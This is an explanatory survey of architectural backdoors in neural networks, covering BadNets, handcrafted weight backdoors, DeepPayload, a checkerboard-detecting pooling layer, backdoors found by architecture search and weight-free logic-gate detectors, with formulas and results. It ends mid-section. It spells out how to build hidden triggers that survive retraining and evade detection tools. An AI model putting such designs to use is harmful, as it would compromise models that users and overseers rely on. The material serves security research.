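# Architectural backdoors in neural networks: from an altered pooling layer in vision models to language models

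## Before 2022: backdoors kept in data and weights

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign", through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its architecture is those operations and the connections between them, as defined in its code or model file. Its weights are the numbers inside the operations that training adjusts. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On any other input, the network works as its user expects. An architectural backdoor is one that someone builds into the network's architecture.

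Until 2022, research on backdoors dealt almost entirely with the weights, and a user who distrusted the weights could train new ones. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a pooling layer altered to react to a checkerboard could survive this retraining. A survey from the Alan Turing Institute, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), lists the training data, the weights and the architecture as places where an attacker can plant a backdoor. Poisoned data acts through the weights that a network learns from it, so poisoning the data and editing the weights directly both put the backdoor in the weights.

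### Architecture and weights in a small image classifier

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each digit is a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the network gets 99.5% of them right.

The image first goes through a convolution, in which the network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. A filter whose weights resemble a certain edge or spot gives a large sum wherever that shape occurs. This network's first layer has 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights, so it produces 16 new grids of numbers. An activation function then changes each number separately. This network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling shrinks the grids by averaging small blocks. After another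 round of the same steps, 512 numbers remain, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce them to ten scores, one for each digit. A final function, softmax, turns these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities.

For a fully connected layer the whole computation fits in one line:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the input to layer $i$ and $a_i$ is its output. Training changes only the weights, $w_i$ and $b_i$ (often called the bias). The activation function $\phi$, the number of layers and the size of each belong to the architecture. With the layer sizes that Gu and colleagues list, the network has about 281,000 weights. More than nine tenths of them are in the larger of the two fully connected layers, and none are in the pooling layers.

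*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* describes pooling as very like a convolution, with some other function in place of the weighted sum. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, a section of an online textbook, works through a grid of three rows and three columns. A window of 2 by 2 fits on it in four positions, and each position yields one number:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix}
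\;\rightarrow\;
\text{maximum}\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad
\text{average}\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\5&6\end{pmatrix},\quad
\text{minimum}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}
$$

The top left window contains 0, 1, 3 and 4, so its maximum is 4, its average 2 and its minimum 0. If a 3 by 3 window covers eight white pixels (value 1) and one black pixel (value 0), maximum pooling gives 1, average pooling gives about 0.89, and minimum pooling gives 0. Minimum pooling returns a high number only if all nine pixels are bright, which makes it a crude test for a solid white patch. The test has no trainable parameters, so it works without training and training can't change it.

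Architecture and weights are often distributed in separate files. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the standard record of a model's weights has entries only for layers with learnable parameters and for a few other stored values. An ordinary pooling layer has no entry, so someone who inspected only that record would miss it. The code defines the model's structure, according to a PyTorch tutorial, so a user has to create the model from its code before loading the weights.

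Other formats store a model's architecture and weights together. ONNX, an open file format for exchanging models, represents a model as a computation graph, whose nodes are basic operations, such as convolution or matrix multiplication, that pass numbers to one another. According to Microsoft's documentation, the same file stores the learned weights as constants. Anyone who can rewrite the file can therefore change either the operations or the weights.

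### The same division in a language model

The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers, and they too consist of an architecture and weights. A transformer's software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A table of weights converts each token number into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the following layers revise. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to that relevance. The model then outputs one logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A key-value cache stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't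 have to recompute them.

The embedding table and the large matrices in each layer are weights. The architecture includes the order of the steps, how attention is computed and how the cache is handled.

### Planting a backdoor in the weights

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Gu and colleagues started from this practice. In their scenario, the user chooses the architecture and sends it to a trainer, who returns the weights. The user then checks the network's accuracy on images the trainer has not seen.

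A dishonest trainer has to pass this check, so task accuracy (accuracy on normal inputs) must stay high. Triggered accuracy, measured on the same inputs with the trigger added, should fall sharply. In a targeted attack, the network gives an output the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for every stop sign with a sticker on it. An untargeted attack only requires the network to give a wrong answer.

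Gu and colleagues saw that the simplest design would add a second network to detect the trigger and a merging layer to override the original network's answer whenever the trigger appeared. They set this design aside because, in their scenario, the user had already fixed the architecture. The remaining question was whether training could find weights that make one ordinary network answer normally without the trigger and change its answer when the trigger appears.

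To plant a backdoor through the training data, an attacker copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and trains the network as usual. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so ordinary accuracy testing would not reveal the backdoor. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also found that some filters in the first layer of such a network had specialised in the trigger, so in this case the backdoor was visible in the weights.

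They repeated the attack on a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. One network made the same error, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights instead of poisoning its training data. They searched a trained model for neurons (single units in a layer) that it could lose with little or no harm to its accuracy. They then changed the surrounding weights so that these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and hardly at all otherwise, and connected them to the logit of the class they wanted. The method involves no training and needs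 only a few sample inputs. On one image collection, it reached a 100% success rate with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000. Across four datasets and four architectures, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points or less.

### What further training does to a weight backdoor

A user who receives a suspicious model can fine-tune it by training the existing weights further on clean data. The user can also retrain it from scratch, which means discarding every weight and training the same architecture on clean data from random values.

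Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor because it adjusts the weights to fit that data, and nothing in the training preserves the hidden behaviour. But the trigger never appears in clean data, so fine-tuning doesn't directly penalise the behaviour. How much of the backdoor survives depends on which weights change and by how much.

In an early example of a backdoor surviving adaptation to a new task, Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored American sign detector to Swedish signs. They used a common method, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the three fully connected layers. The trigger lowered the adapted network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network without the backdoor, adapted the same way, it lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that detected the trigger were in the layers that had not been retrained, although Gu and colleagues describe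 the backdoor as persisting through retraining.

Hong and colleagues tried to protect their backdoor against fine-tuning by setting the altered neurons to stay near zero on clean inputs. Training adjusts a weight according to its effect on the error, and a weight that feeds an inactive neuron has no effect, so it stays the same. After five epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on the original task, their least durable backdoor still worked on 88% of triggered images, compared with 82% for the least durable backdoor made by poisoning the training data.

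Bober-Irizar and colleagues later found the opposite when they fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while the handcrafted backdoor was gone after one epoch. The two results could both be right, because Hong's protection relies on certain neurons staying inactive on clean inputs, and a new dataset may well activate them, though neither group tested this explanation. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, and its effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

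Hong and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning always succeeds if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to training from scratch. This sits a little awkwardly with their own trick, since a weight that receives no adjustment does not move however long the training lasts. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem. Random numbers replace the weights that held the backdoor, and clean data gives the network no reason to learn it again. (The data does have to be clean. A user who retrains on the poisoned images will get the BadNets backdoor back.)

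Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this. They planted both kinds of weight backdoor in a standard image network and confirmed that each worked more than 90% of the time. They then replaced all the weights with random values and trained the network on a collection of faces. Afterwards the trigger affected these networks no more than it affected one that had never had a backdoor.

So retraining from scratch looked like a complete remedy, though it required the computation that the user had hoped to avoid. That conclusion was sound as long as only the weights were suspect. Gu and colleagues had the user supply the architecture, and Hong and colleagues limited their attacker to changing weights. Hong and colleagues also proposed a more ambitious safeguard, a cryptographic proof that the trainer had followed the prescribed procedure, but it would not protect against a bad architecture that was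 part of that procedure.

### DeepPayload

One attack from this period did change the structure of a model. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) targets the compiled models inside phone apps, whose weights are frozen and won't be retrained. The attack turns such a model back into its graph of operations and adds a bypass from input to output, leaving the original weights unchanged. The bypass, much like the second network that Gu and colleagues had set aside, contains a trigger detector, along with a few arithmetic operations that act as a switch. If the detector finds the trigger, the switch replaces the model's answer with the attacker's.

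The triggers were physical objects in front of a camera. Li and colleagues tested the detector on photographs from 30 users. With a warning icon on a phone screen as the trigger, it classified 93.5% of the images correctly. This is their headline success rate, but it includes photographs without the trigger; the detector recognized the icon in 89.3% of the photographs that showed it. It did worse with a handwritten letter (78.5% of images correct) and a face mask (81.0%). The bypass lowered the accuracy of five well-known image models by at most 1.4 percentage points and added less than two milliseconds per image. The attack also succeeded on 54 of the 116 Android apps they tried, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. These 54 apps kept running normally with the altered model inside.

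DeepPayload is close to the later architectural backdoors, but it would probably not survive retraining. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their purpose did not require it. A developer retraining the model would normally start from the original code and compile a new file without the bypass. Even if someone retrained the altered graph from random values, the trigger detector would lose its 30,625 weights, because it is itself a small trained network. To survive retraining, a backdoor needs a detector made only of fixed operations, such as pooling, and it has to be in the code people train from.

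## 2022: a pooling layer that reacts to a checkerboard

In June 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues published a backdoor that met both conditions. Its trigger detector has no trainable parameters and is part of the code of an image classifier, in a pooling layer that also reacts to a small checkerboard. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

Bober-Irizar's group knew of only two similar earlier attacks, DeepPayload and a construction by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. The latter adds a component to a network that checks the input for a hidden digital signature. Childress and colleagues credit Bober-Irizar's group with the term "model architectural backdoor".

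### What the attacker and the user can do

The attacker supplies a model, and the user either runs it directly after checking its accuracy on ordinary images, fine-tunes it, or takes only the architecture and retrains from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the default in popular libraries such as Keras. People also often reuse architectures by copying model definitions from open-source projects. Even standard networks such as ResNet circulate in several slightly different versions, so a small change might not look suspicious.

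The backdoor may contain only common network components, and the attacker can't run other code on the user's machine. Once the user has the model, the attacker can't set any weights or decide which of them are trainable. Without that last restriction, the attacker could simply train a small detector like the one in DeepPayload, put it in the network and freeze its weights.

### The replaced layer

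Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with smaller filters to suit 32-by-32-pixel images. Between its convolutional and fully connected layers, an adaptive average pooling layer shrinks each grid of features (the numbers the convolutions produce) to 6 by 6 by averaging blocks of whatever size gives that result.

The attack replaces this pooling layer and adds a connection that carries the original image directly to the new layer, bypassing all the convolutions. The new layer pools the features as before, but it also runs a trigger detector on the image and adds the detector's output to the pooled features. If the detector outputs zero, the result is the same as in the ordinary network. If it outputs a very large number, the fully connected layers receive meaningless input.

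The extra connection is necessary because the attacker doesn't know what the convolutional layers will compute. Their weights are learned only when the user trains the network, and even two training runs on the same data put the filters in a different order. A filter that responds to vertical edges might be the third in one run and the eleventh in another, so fixed operations applied to these features could not reliably recognise the checkerboard. They can recognise it in the raw image, where a white pixel has the same value in every run.

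The equation for a fully connected layer shows what the large number does. Let $h$ stand for the pooled features, $u$ for the positions where the detector adds its signal and $c$ for the size of that signal. With ReLU as the activation function $\phi$,

$$\phi\bigl(W(h + c\,u) + b\bigr) \approx c\,\phi(W u) \qquad \text{when } c \text{ is very large.}$$

The picture's features, $h$, have dropped out. The same happens in later layers, so the final scores depend on the weights and the trigger's position, and hardly at all on what the picture shows. The network should therefore give every triggered image the same label with high confidence. The attacker can't predict which label, because that depends on $W$.

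### A white patch

Their first detector looked for a block of 3 by 3 white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white in each of the three colour channels. The layer begins by transforming every value $x$ separately:

$$(e^{\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}, \qquad \beta = 1,\ \delta = 1,\ \alpha = 10.$$

The formula gives $(e-1)^{10}$, or about 224, for a white pixel, exactly 0 for mid-grey, and about 0.01 for black. Because of the tenth power, even a light grey of 0.5 gives only 0.013, so in practice the formula picks out pixels that are very nearly white.

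Minimum pooling over 3 by 3 windows then lets only a solid white block through. The layer then takes the largest value across the colour channels, shrinks the result to 6 by 6 with average pooling and adds it to the features.

This detector, called NaiveMAB, also reacts to many ordinary pictures, because a white background or an overexposed sky contains nine white pixels in a square. When that happens during training, the backdoor corrupts the features of a clean picture, and training adjusts the weights to limit the damage. One way to do this is to learn a second function equal to the backdoor and subtract it.

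### The checkerboard

The improved detector looks for white and black pixels in the same small window, which is a much rarer combination. It computes

$$A = \operatorname{avgpool}\bigl[(e^{\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\bigr] \times \operatorname{avgpool}\bigl[(e^{-\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\bigr].$$

The first average is large if the window contains white pixels. The minus sign in the second swaps black and white, so the second average is large if the window contains black pixels. The product of the two averages is large only if the window contains both. Minimum pooling would not work here, because it would require every pixel in the window to be both white and black.

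With the same constants as in the white-patch version, a few windows of 3 by 3 pixels score as follows.

| Window | Average for white | Average for black | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkerboard, five white and four black pixels | 124.7 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.01 | about 2.3 |
| All black | 0.01 | 224.4 | about 2.3 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight edge, three white and six black pixels | 74.8 | 149.6 | about 11,200 |
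| Checkerboard with values of 0.9 and −0.9 | 24.4 | 19.5 | about 480 |
| Checkerboard with values of 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | about 0.00004 |

The checkerboard scores more than 5,000 times as high as a white patch. But an average doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so a sharp edge between pure white and pure black scores nearly as high as the checkerboard. The layer therefore detects extreme contrast within three pixels. It can still work on photographs because full contrast between neighbouring pixels is uncommon there and the score drops sharply as soon as the contrast weakens. It would probably fire constantly on scanned text, with black letters on white paper.

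(The formula above contains a correction. In the paper the exponent $\alpha$ stands after the closing bracket of each average, so a reader could take it to mean that the layer averages first and then raises the result to the tenth power. That version doesn't work. Bright and dark pixels partly cancel in the average, the checkerboard scores about 0.000003, and the white patch still scores 2.3. The white-patch detector applies the power to each pixel before pooling, and the checkerboard detector has to do the same.)

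The layer then shrinks the scores with adaptive maximum pooling, which keeps the highest value in each block, and adds them to the ordinary features. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained AlexNet with each detector on clean data, the checkerboard version was more accurate on the task. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the trigger was present. They used the checkerboard detector in all later experiments, mostly on VGG-11, another standard image network, with the checkerboard in the bottom left corner.

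### Direct use

To test the case where a user runs the model unchanged, the researchers compared the three backdoors on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing would classify about 10% of them correctly.

| Attack | Task accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
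| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

These results are best cases. Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained 50 models for each attack and, among those with at least 75% task accuracy, chose the one that lost the largest share of its accuracy to the trigger. This is fair for direct use, since a real attacker could also train many models and hand over the best, but the results are a poor guide to how a typical model behaves.

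An attacker who expected victims to use the model directly would have no reason to prefer the architectural backdoor. BadNets is just as damaging and lowers task accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the altered layer.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

The main argument for altering the layer is that the backdoor can survive when the user trains the network. In the fine-tuning test on traffic signs, the attacker trained a model on 19,829 German images in ten classes, and the user fine-tuned it on 3,158 Belgian images. Fine-tuning wore away the two weight backdoors, but the architectural backdoor remained for all 20 epochs.

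Its triggered accuracy did fluctuate slightly during this time. Bober-Irizar and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to changes in the one class that the network assigned to all triggered images. This agrees with the equation above. Fine-tuning changes $W$, so it can change the predicted class, and each class makes up a different share of the test images.

In the harder test, the attacker trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and the user retrained it from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities from the IMDB-Wiki collection, so both the weights and the task changed. The researchers repeated the training 50 times for each attack, this time to measure how much the results varied, so this is better evidence than the selected models in the table.

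The trigger reduced the accuracy of networks with the altered layer to chance. For the face collection, the paper describes an eightfold loss of accuracy in one passage and a tenfold loss in another. With 12 classes, either loss leaves accuracy close to chance. The difference from networks without a backdoor was statistically significant. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs.

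The paper also shows the answers for four of the faces. Without the trigger, the network with the altered layer named all four people correctly, though its confidence in one of them was only 37%, compared with 91% in a network without a backdoor. With the checkerboard in the corner, it identified all four as Will Smith with 100% confidence. Nobody had chosen Will Smith as the target; with this set of weights, the large number happened to give his class the highest score.

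These experiments show that a backdoor can survive the loss of every weight and a change of task. However, they covered only two architectures, both rather old and simple, with images at most 48 pixels wide and tasks with no more than 12 classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues write that the same layer would fit into any architecture.

### What the backdoor needs in order to survive

From this work they derived three requirements for an architectural backdoor.

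The backdoor needs a path from the input to the output that training can't block. The 2022 version of the paper requires this path to have no learnable parts, which is odd because its own design doesn't meet that requirement. The signal passes through the fully connected layers, which could in principle learn to cancel it by making $Wu$ equal to zero. The 2023 version still calls a path without learnable parts ideal, but accepts trainable layers as long as the detector rarely fires during training. This seems right, because nothing in training pushes $Wu$ towards zero unless the signal appears in the training data and causes errors there.

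The detector has to be weight-agnostic, meaning that it works the same way whatever the weights are. Exponentials and pooling are one way to achieve this. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also suggested building logic gates from fixed operations, an idea that became the basis of detectors for arbitrary triggers in 2024.

For a targeted attack, the architecture also has to treat the classes differently. In an ordinary classifier, the connections to "frog" and "truck" are identical in form, and only training makes one output mean frog and the other truck. A signal that enters before these connections can't favour a class the attacker has picked. The 2022 version of the paper concluded that its backdoor could not be used for targeted attacks.

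The 2023 version reports a way round this, which is to change the last part of VGG-11, a small image classifier, so that the detector's signal goes to a single output of the attacker's choice. The targeted backdoor survived retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the network assigned every triggered image to the chosen class, whichever class that was. This variant is also closer to the ideal path, since the signal no longer has to pass through several trainable layers. However, one output now has a connection that the others lack, which a person reading the code could easily notice, so the paper concentrates on the untargeted version.

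### Weaknesses of the checkerboard design

The detector gives a nonzero score even when there is no checkerboard. An all-white window scores 2.3 instead of 0, and a sharp black and white edge can score thousands. These false alarms lower task accuracy and make it possible for the network to unlearn the backdoor during training.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include four of the original paper's five, reports that the checkerboard backdoor activated only some of the time and that training could disable it. The altered layer also had to be in place before training. A network trained with it adapts to the small signal that leaks from the detector on clean images, but if an attacker adds the layer to a finished network, the leak reduces accuracy. The design also used operations that ONNX did not support, which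 would be a problem wherever users convert their models to that format.

None of this prevents the attack on a user who retrains from scratch, because that user trains with the layer in place. The backdoor's unreliability matters more, because an attacker who publishes only code can't train 50 models and pick the best one. The user trains a single model, and the backdoor may not survive that training.

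### Searching for a backdoored architecture

Anyone who compares the altered pooling layer with the original can see the extra operations. An attacker might prefer an architecture made only of ordinary components, connected in a way that makes it react to a trigger. Neural architecture search, the automated design of networks, seems like a natural tool for finding one, because the networks it produces are already so irregular that few people would expect to understand why a given connection is there.

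Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried this with DARTS, a search method that treats the choice among candidate operations as a set of adjustable numbers and improves them step by step, much as training improves weights. They added a quantity for the search to minimise:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = L_{\text{val}} - L_{\text{trig}}$$

Here $L_{\text{val}}$ is the network's error on clean validation images and $L_{\text{trig}}$ is its error on the same images with the trigger. The result is negative if the trigger increases the error. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its description. An earlier attempt that only maximised $L_{\text{trig}}$ had produced networks that performed badly with or without the trigger.

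On MNIST's handwritten digits, the search pushed this quantity below zero, but only by a few hundredths, and the trigger did not meaningfully change the network's answers. Fine-tuning removed even this weak effect within a few epochs. The only backdoors the search found that lasted relied on impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values in a network whose input pixels are always positive. Bober-Irizar and colleagues attributed the weak results to the limited set of connections that DARTS can explore, and expected a richer search to do better.

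Within a few months, Pang, Li and colleagues had more success in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), but they did so by changing the problem and giving up the fixed trigger. In their attack, a second neural network, the trigger generator, produces a different pattern for each image. The attacker searches for an architecture that such a generator can easily fool into giving the attacker's chosen class. The attacker then publishes only the architecture and keeps the generator, and the user trains the architecture on clean data. The final version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *The Dark Side of AutoML*.

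Testing a candidate architecture properly would mean training the network and then training a generator against it, which is far too slow to repeat thousands of times. Pang and colleagues found a shortcut that needs no training. They give the candidate random weights $\theta$, attach an untrained generator $g$ with weights $\vartheta$, and calculate how the network's output would respond to small changes in the generator:

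$$\hat\Theta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[J J^{\top}\bigr], \qquad J = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

The matrix $\hat\Theta$ is called a neural tangent kernel, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When $\kappa$ is low, the generator should train quickly, which should make the architecture easy to attack. To check this, the researchers trained 900 random architectures and a generator for each. Architectures with a low $\kappa$ tended to be more vulnerable, while accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to vulnerability.

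The search imitates evolution. It starts with 50 random architectures. In each of 4,000 rounds, it draws ten of them, takes the one with the lowest $\kappa$, swaps one of its operations for another and replaces the oldest of the 50 with the result. The possible operations, all standard, are two sizes of convolution, average pooling, a direct connection and no connection. Together they allow 15,625 architectures.

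Pang and colleagues compared the winner with ResNet18, a common human-designed network, and with two random architectures. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

| Architecture | Task accuracy | Success at first | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Found by the search | 94.3% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
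| ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Random architecture I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Random architecture II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The search clearly made a difference. After retraining with new random weights, and with the generator unchanged, the targeted attack succeeded about twice as often on the chosen architecture as on ResNet18. But it also succeeded far more often than the 10% expected from chance on ResNet18 and the random architectures, which nobody had tampered with. Retraining random architecture II barely reduced the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the chosen architecture's advantage over ResNet18 after retraining was only about five percentage points (49.5% against 44.4%).

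So a good part of this attack is in the generator, which has learned patterns that mislead many networks trained on the same images. The architecture makes its job easier. That is a weaker thing than the checkerboard layer, which contains its own detector and needs no help from a second network. The retraining test was weaker as well, since Pang and colleagues retrained on the same data that the generator had learned from, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched from everyday objects to faces. (Pang and colleagues also describe the checkerboard backdoor as needing poisoned data during training. It doesn't; the networks in those experiments trained on clean images.)

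The attack succeeds much more often if the attacker can also tamper with the user's data. When Pang and colleagues added triggered images to the fine-tuning data, at a rate of one in 10,000, the success rate rose to about 100% and task accuracy stayed the same.

Two well-known backdoor detection tools found nothing wrong with the chosen architecture, or with the other three under the same attack. Pang and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because the triggers change. One of the tools, Neural Cleanse, looks for a single pattern that works on every image, and this attack has no such pattern.

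It remains unclear what makes the chosen architecture so vulnerable. Pang and colleagues tried all 32 ways of assigning the two convolution sizes to five of its connections. Task accuracy stayed between about 92% and 95%, but the attack's success rate ranged from 48% to 87%. The researchers suspected that certain combinations form shortcuts that respond to trigger patterns, but did not know which ones or why. Someone inspecting such a network would therefore have no particular component to look for.

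## 2024: detectors for any trigger, and why training cannot remove them

The checkerboard layer recognised one pattern, and an attacker who wanted a different trigger would have had to work out a new formula by hand. In February 2024 Langford and colleagues described a general method for building detectors for any pattern. The detectors consist of ordinary operations without weights and connect to the network in a way that training can't undo. They published the final version of the paper in 2025 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

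In this scenario, the attacker can change only the file that defines the architecture. The user checks this file for obvious tricks, such as an "if" statement that tests for a particular input. The user then trains the model from scratch, checks its accuracy and converts it to a computation graph in a format such as ONNX. The conversion keeps only operations that the format supports, so the backdoor must be built from those operations.

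### A logic gate without weights

A logic gate is a small function whose inputs and output are 0 or 1. The NAND gate (short for "not and") outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it outputs 1. Langford and colleagues make one from addition, subtraction and the sign function, which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number:

$$\operatorname{NAND}(a,b)=\operatorname{sign}\bigl((1-a)+(1-b)\bigr)$$

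| $a$ | $b$ | $(1-a)+(1-b)$ | Output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NAND gates alone can compute any function of zeros and ones. A NAND gate that receives the same value on both inputs reverses it, which gives NOT. Reversing the output of a NAND gate gives AND, and reversing both of its inputs gives OR. Any function of zeros and ones can be written as a list of the input combinations for which the answer is 1. AND and NOT gates can check for each combination on the list, and OR gates can combine the checks. A detector for one fixed trigger is an easy case, because its list has only one combination of white and black pixels.

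The paper's worked example is a small network with a detector that reads four of its input values. (The caption gives the trigger as 1110, while the printed code responds to 1000. The principle is the same.)

The gate does not round its inputs. If both are 0.999, the sum is 0.002 and its sign is 1, so the gate gives the same output as for two zeros. A detector built this way for a black and white pattern does not respond to any shade of grey, which prevents false alarms. But it would also miss a trigger that image compression had altered even slightly, unless an earlier operation rounded the pixels to 0 or 1.

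The sign formula is only one of many possibilities. Langford and colleagues ran a random search through combinations of standard operations that have no weights and compared each result with the NAND truth table. With four operations they found 1,067 formulas that match it exactly and another 7,709 that come close. The number of solutions grew roughly exponentially as they allowed more operations, up to ten. One of the near misses is

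$$\cos\bigl(\tan(\min(a,\sinh b))\bigr).$$

Few people would recognise this formula as a logic gate. If either input is 0, the minimum is 0 and the formula gives exactly 1. If both are 1, the minimum is 1, its tangent is about 1.557, and the cosine of that is about 0.013.

### A better checkerboard detector

One of the paper's example detectors finds a checkerboard using only pooling, with no logic gates. It also avoids a fault of the 2022 design, which scored a sharp edge nearly as high as a checkerboard.

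It processes windows of 2 by 2 pixels, with white as 1 and black as −1. In each window, it takes the larger value in each column, then the smaller of these two. Separately, it takes the smaller value in each row, then the larger of these two. It then multiplies the column result by the row result.

| Window | Column result | Row result | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkerboard | 1 | −1 | −1 |
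| All white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White above black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White to the left of black | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Of the 16 ways to fill such a window with black and white pixels, the two checkerboards give −1 and the other 14 give 1. Lower contrast weakens the signal, so a checkerboard of 0.5 and −0.5 gives −0.25.

### Why training has no effect

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an input $x$, and let $d(x)$ be the detector's score. Suppose that $d(x)$ has the same value $v$ on every input that contains the trigger, and is rarely equal to $v$ otherwise. Langford and colleagues first sharpen this score into one that is 1 for triggered inputs and close to 0 for the rest:

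$$d^*(x)=\bigl(1-\operatorname{ReLU}(d(x)-v)\bigr)^{\alpha}\,\bigl(1-\operatorname{ReLU}(v-d(x))\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

One of the two ReLUs always gives zero, so at least one of the two brackets is always 1. The expression therefore equals $(1-|d(x)-v|)^{\alpha}$, and it depends only on the gap between the score and $v$. The altered network then outputs

$$f^*(x)=f(x)\,\bigl(1-d^*(x)\bigr).$$

When the trigger is present, $d^*(x)$ is 1, so the network multiplies its whole output by zero. The weights appear only in $f(x)$, so their values cannot change this result. The output is zero whether the user has fine-tuned the weights, trained them from scratch on another dataset, or left them at their random initial values.

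Training can't learn a way around this either, because it relies on the effect of each weight $w$ on the output, and here

$$\frac{\partial f^*(x)}{\partial w}=\bigl(1-d^*(x)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}.$$

This is also zero for a triggered input, so even if the user's training data included correctly labeled triggered images, the network would learn nothing from them. For a clean input with $d^*(x)=0$, the adjustment is exactly what it would be without the backdoor, which the 2022 layer did not guarantee.

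The argument is sound, but it places strict demands on the detector. With $\alpha=20$, the sharpened score behaves as follows.

| Gap between $d(x)$ and $v$ | $d^*(x)$ | Factor applied to the output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | about 0.000001 | almost exactly 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | about 1,000,000 | about −1,000,000 |

At a gap of 2, the backdoor fires by mistake. At a gap of 3, it multiplies every logit by a huge negative number, so the model predicts the class that had the lowest logit. A user would immediately notice this on ordinary images, so the attacker has to scale the detector's score to stay within 2 of $v$, and preferably within about 1.5.

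The pooling detector scores a checkerboard −1 and a plain white area 1. Because the gap is exactly 2, a patch of overexposed sky would set off the backdoor. Halving the scores would prevent this. A detector made of exact logic gates outputs only 0 or 1, so it needs no scaling.

A small gap on a triggered image is also a problem for the attacker. With a gap of 0.01, the network multiplies all its logits by 0.18, which lowers its confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change. If the multiplication comes at the end of the network, the attack works only when $d(x)$ equals $v$ up to rounding error. An attacker can achieve this by editing a digital image, but it would be much harder with a physical trigger in front of a camera. In the paper's example, a driver wants a camera on a private road to misread a licence plate with a sticker next to it. This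 attack would need a more tolerant detector than the one in the proof.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An output of all zeros gives every class the same score, so each class in a ten-class task gets a probability of 10%. This makes the attack untargeted. For a targeted attack, the paper's small example network connects the detector to the logits differently.

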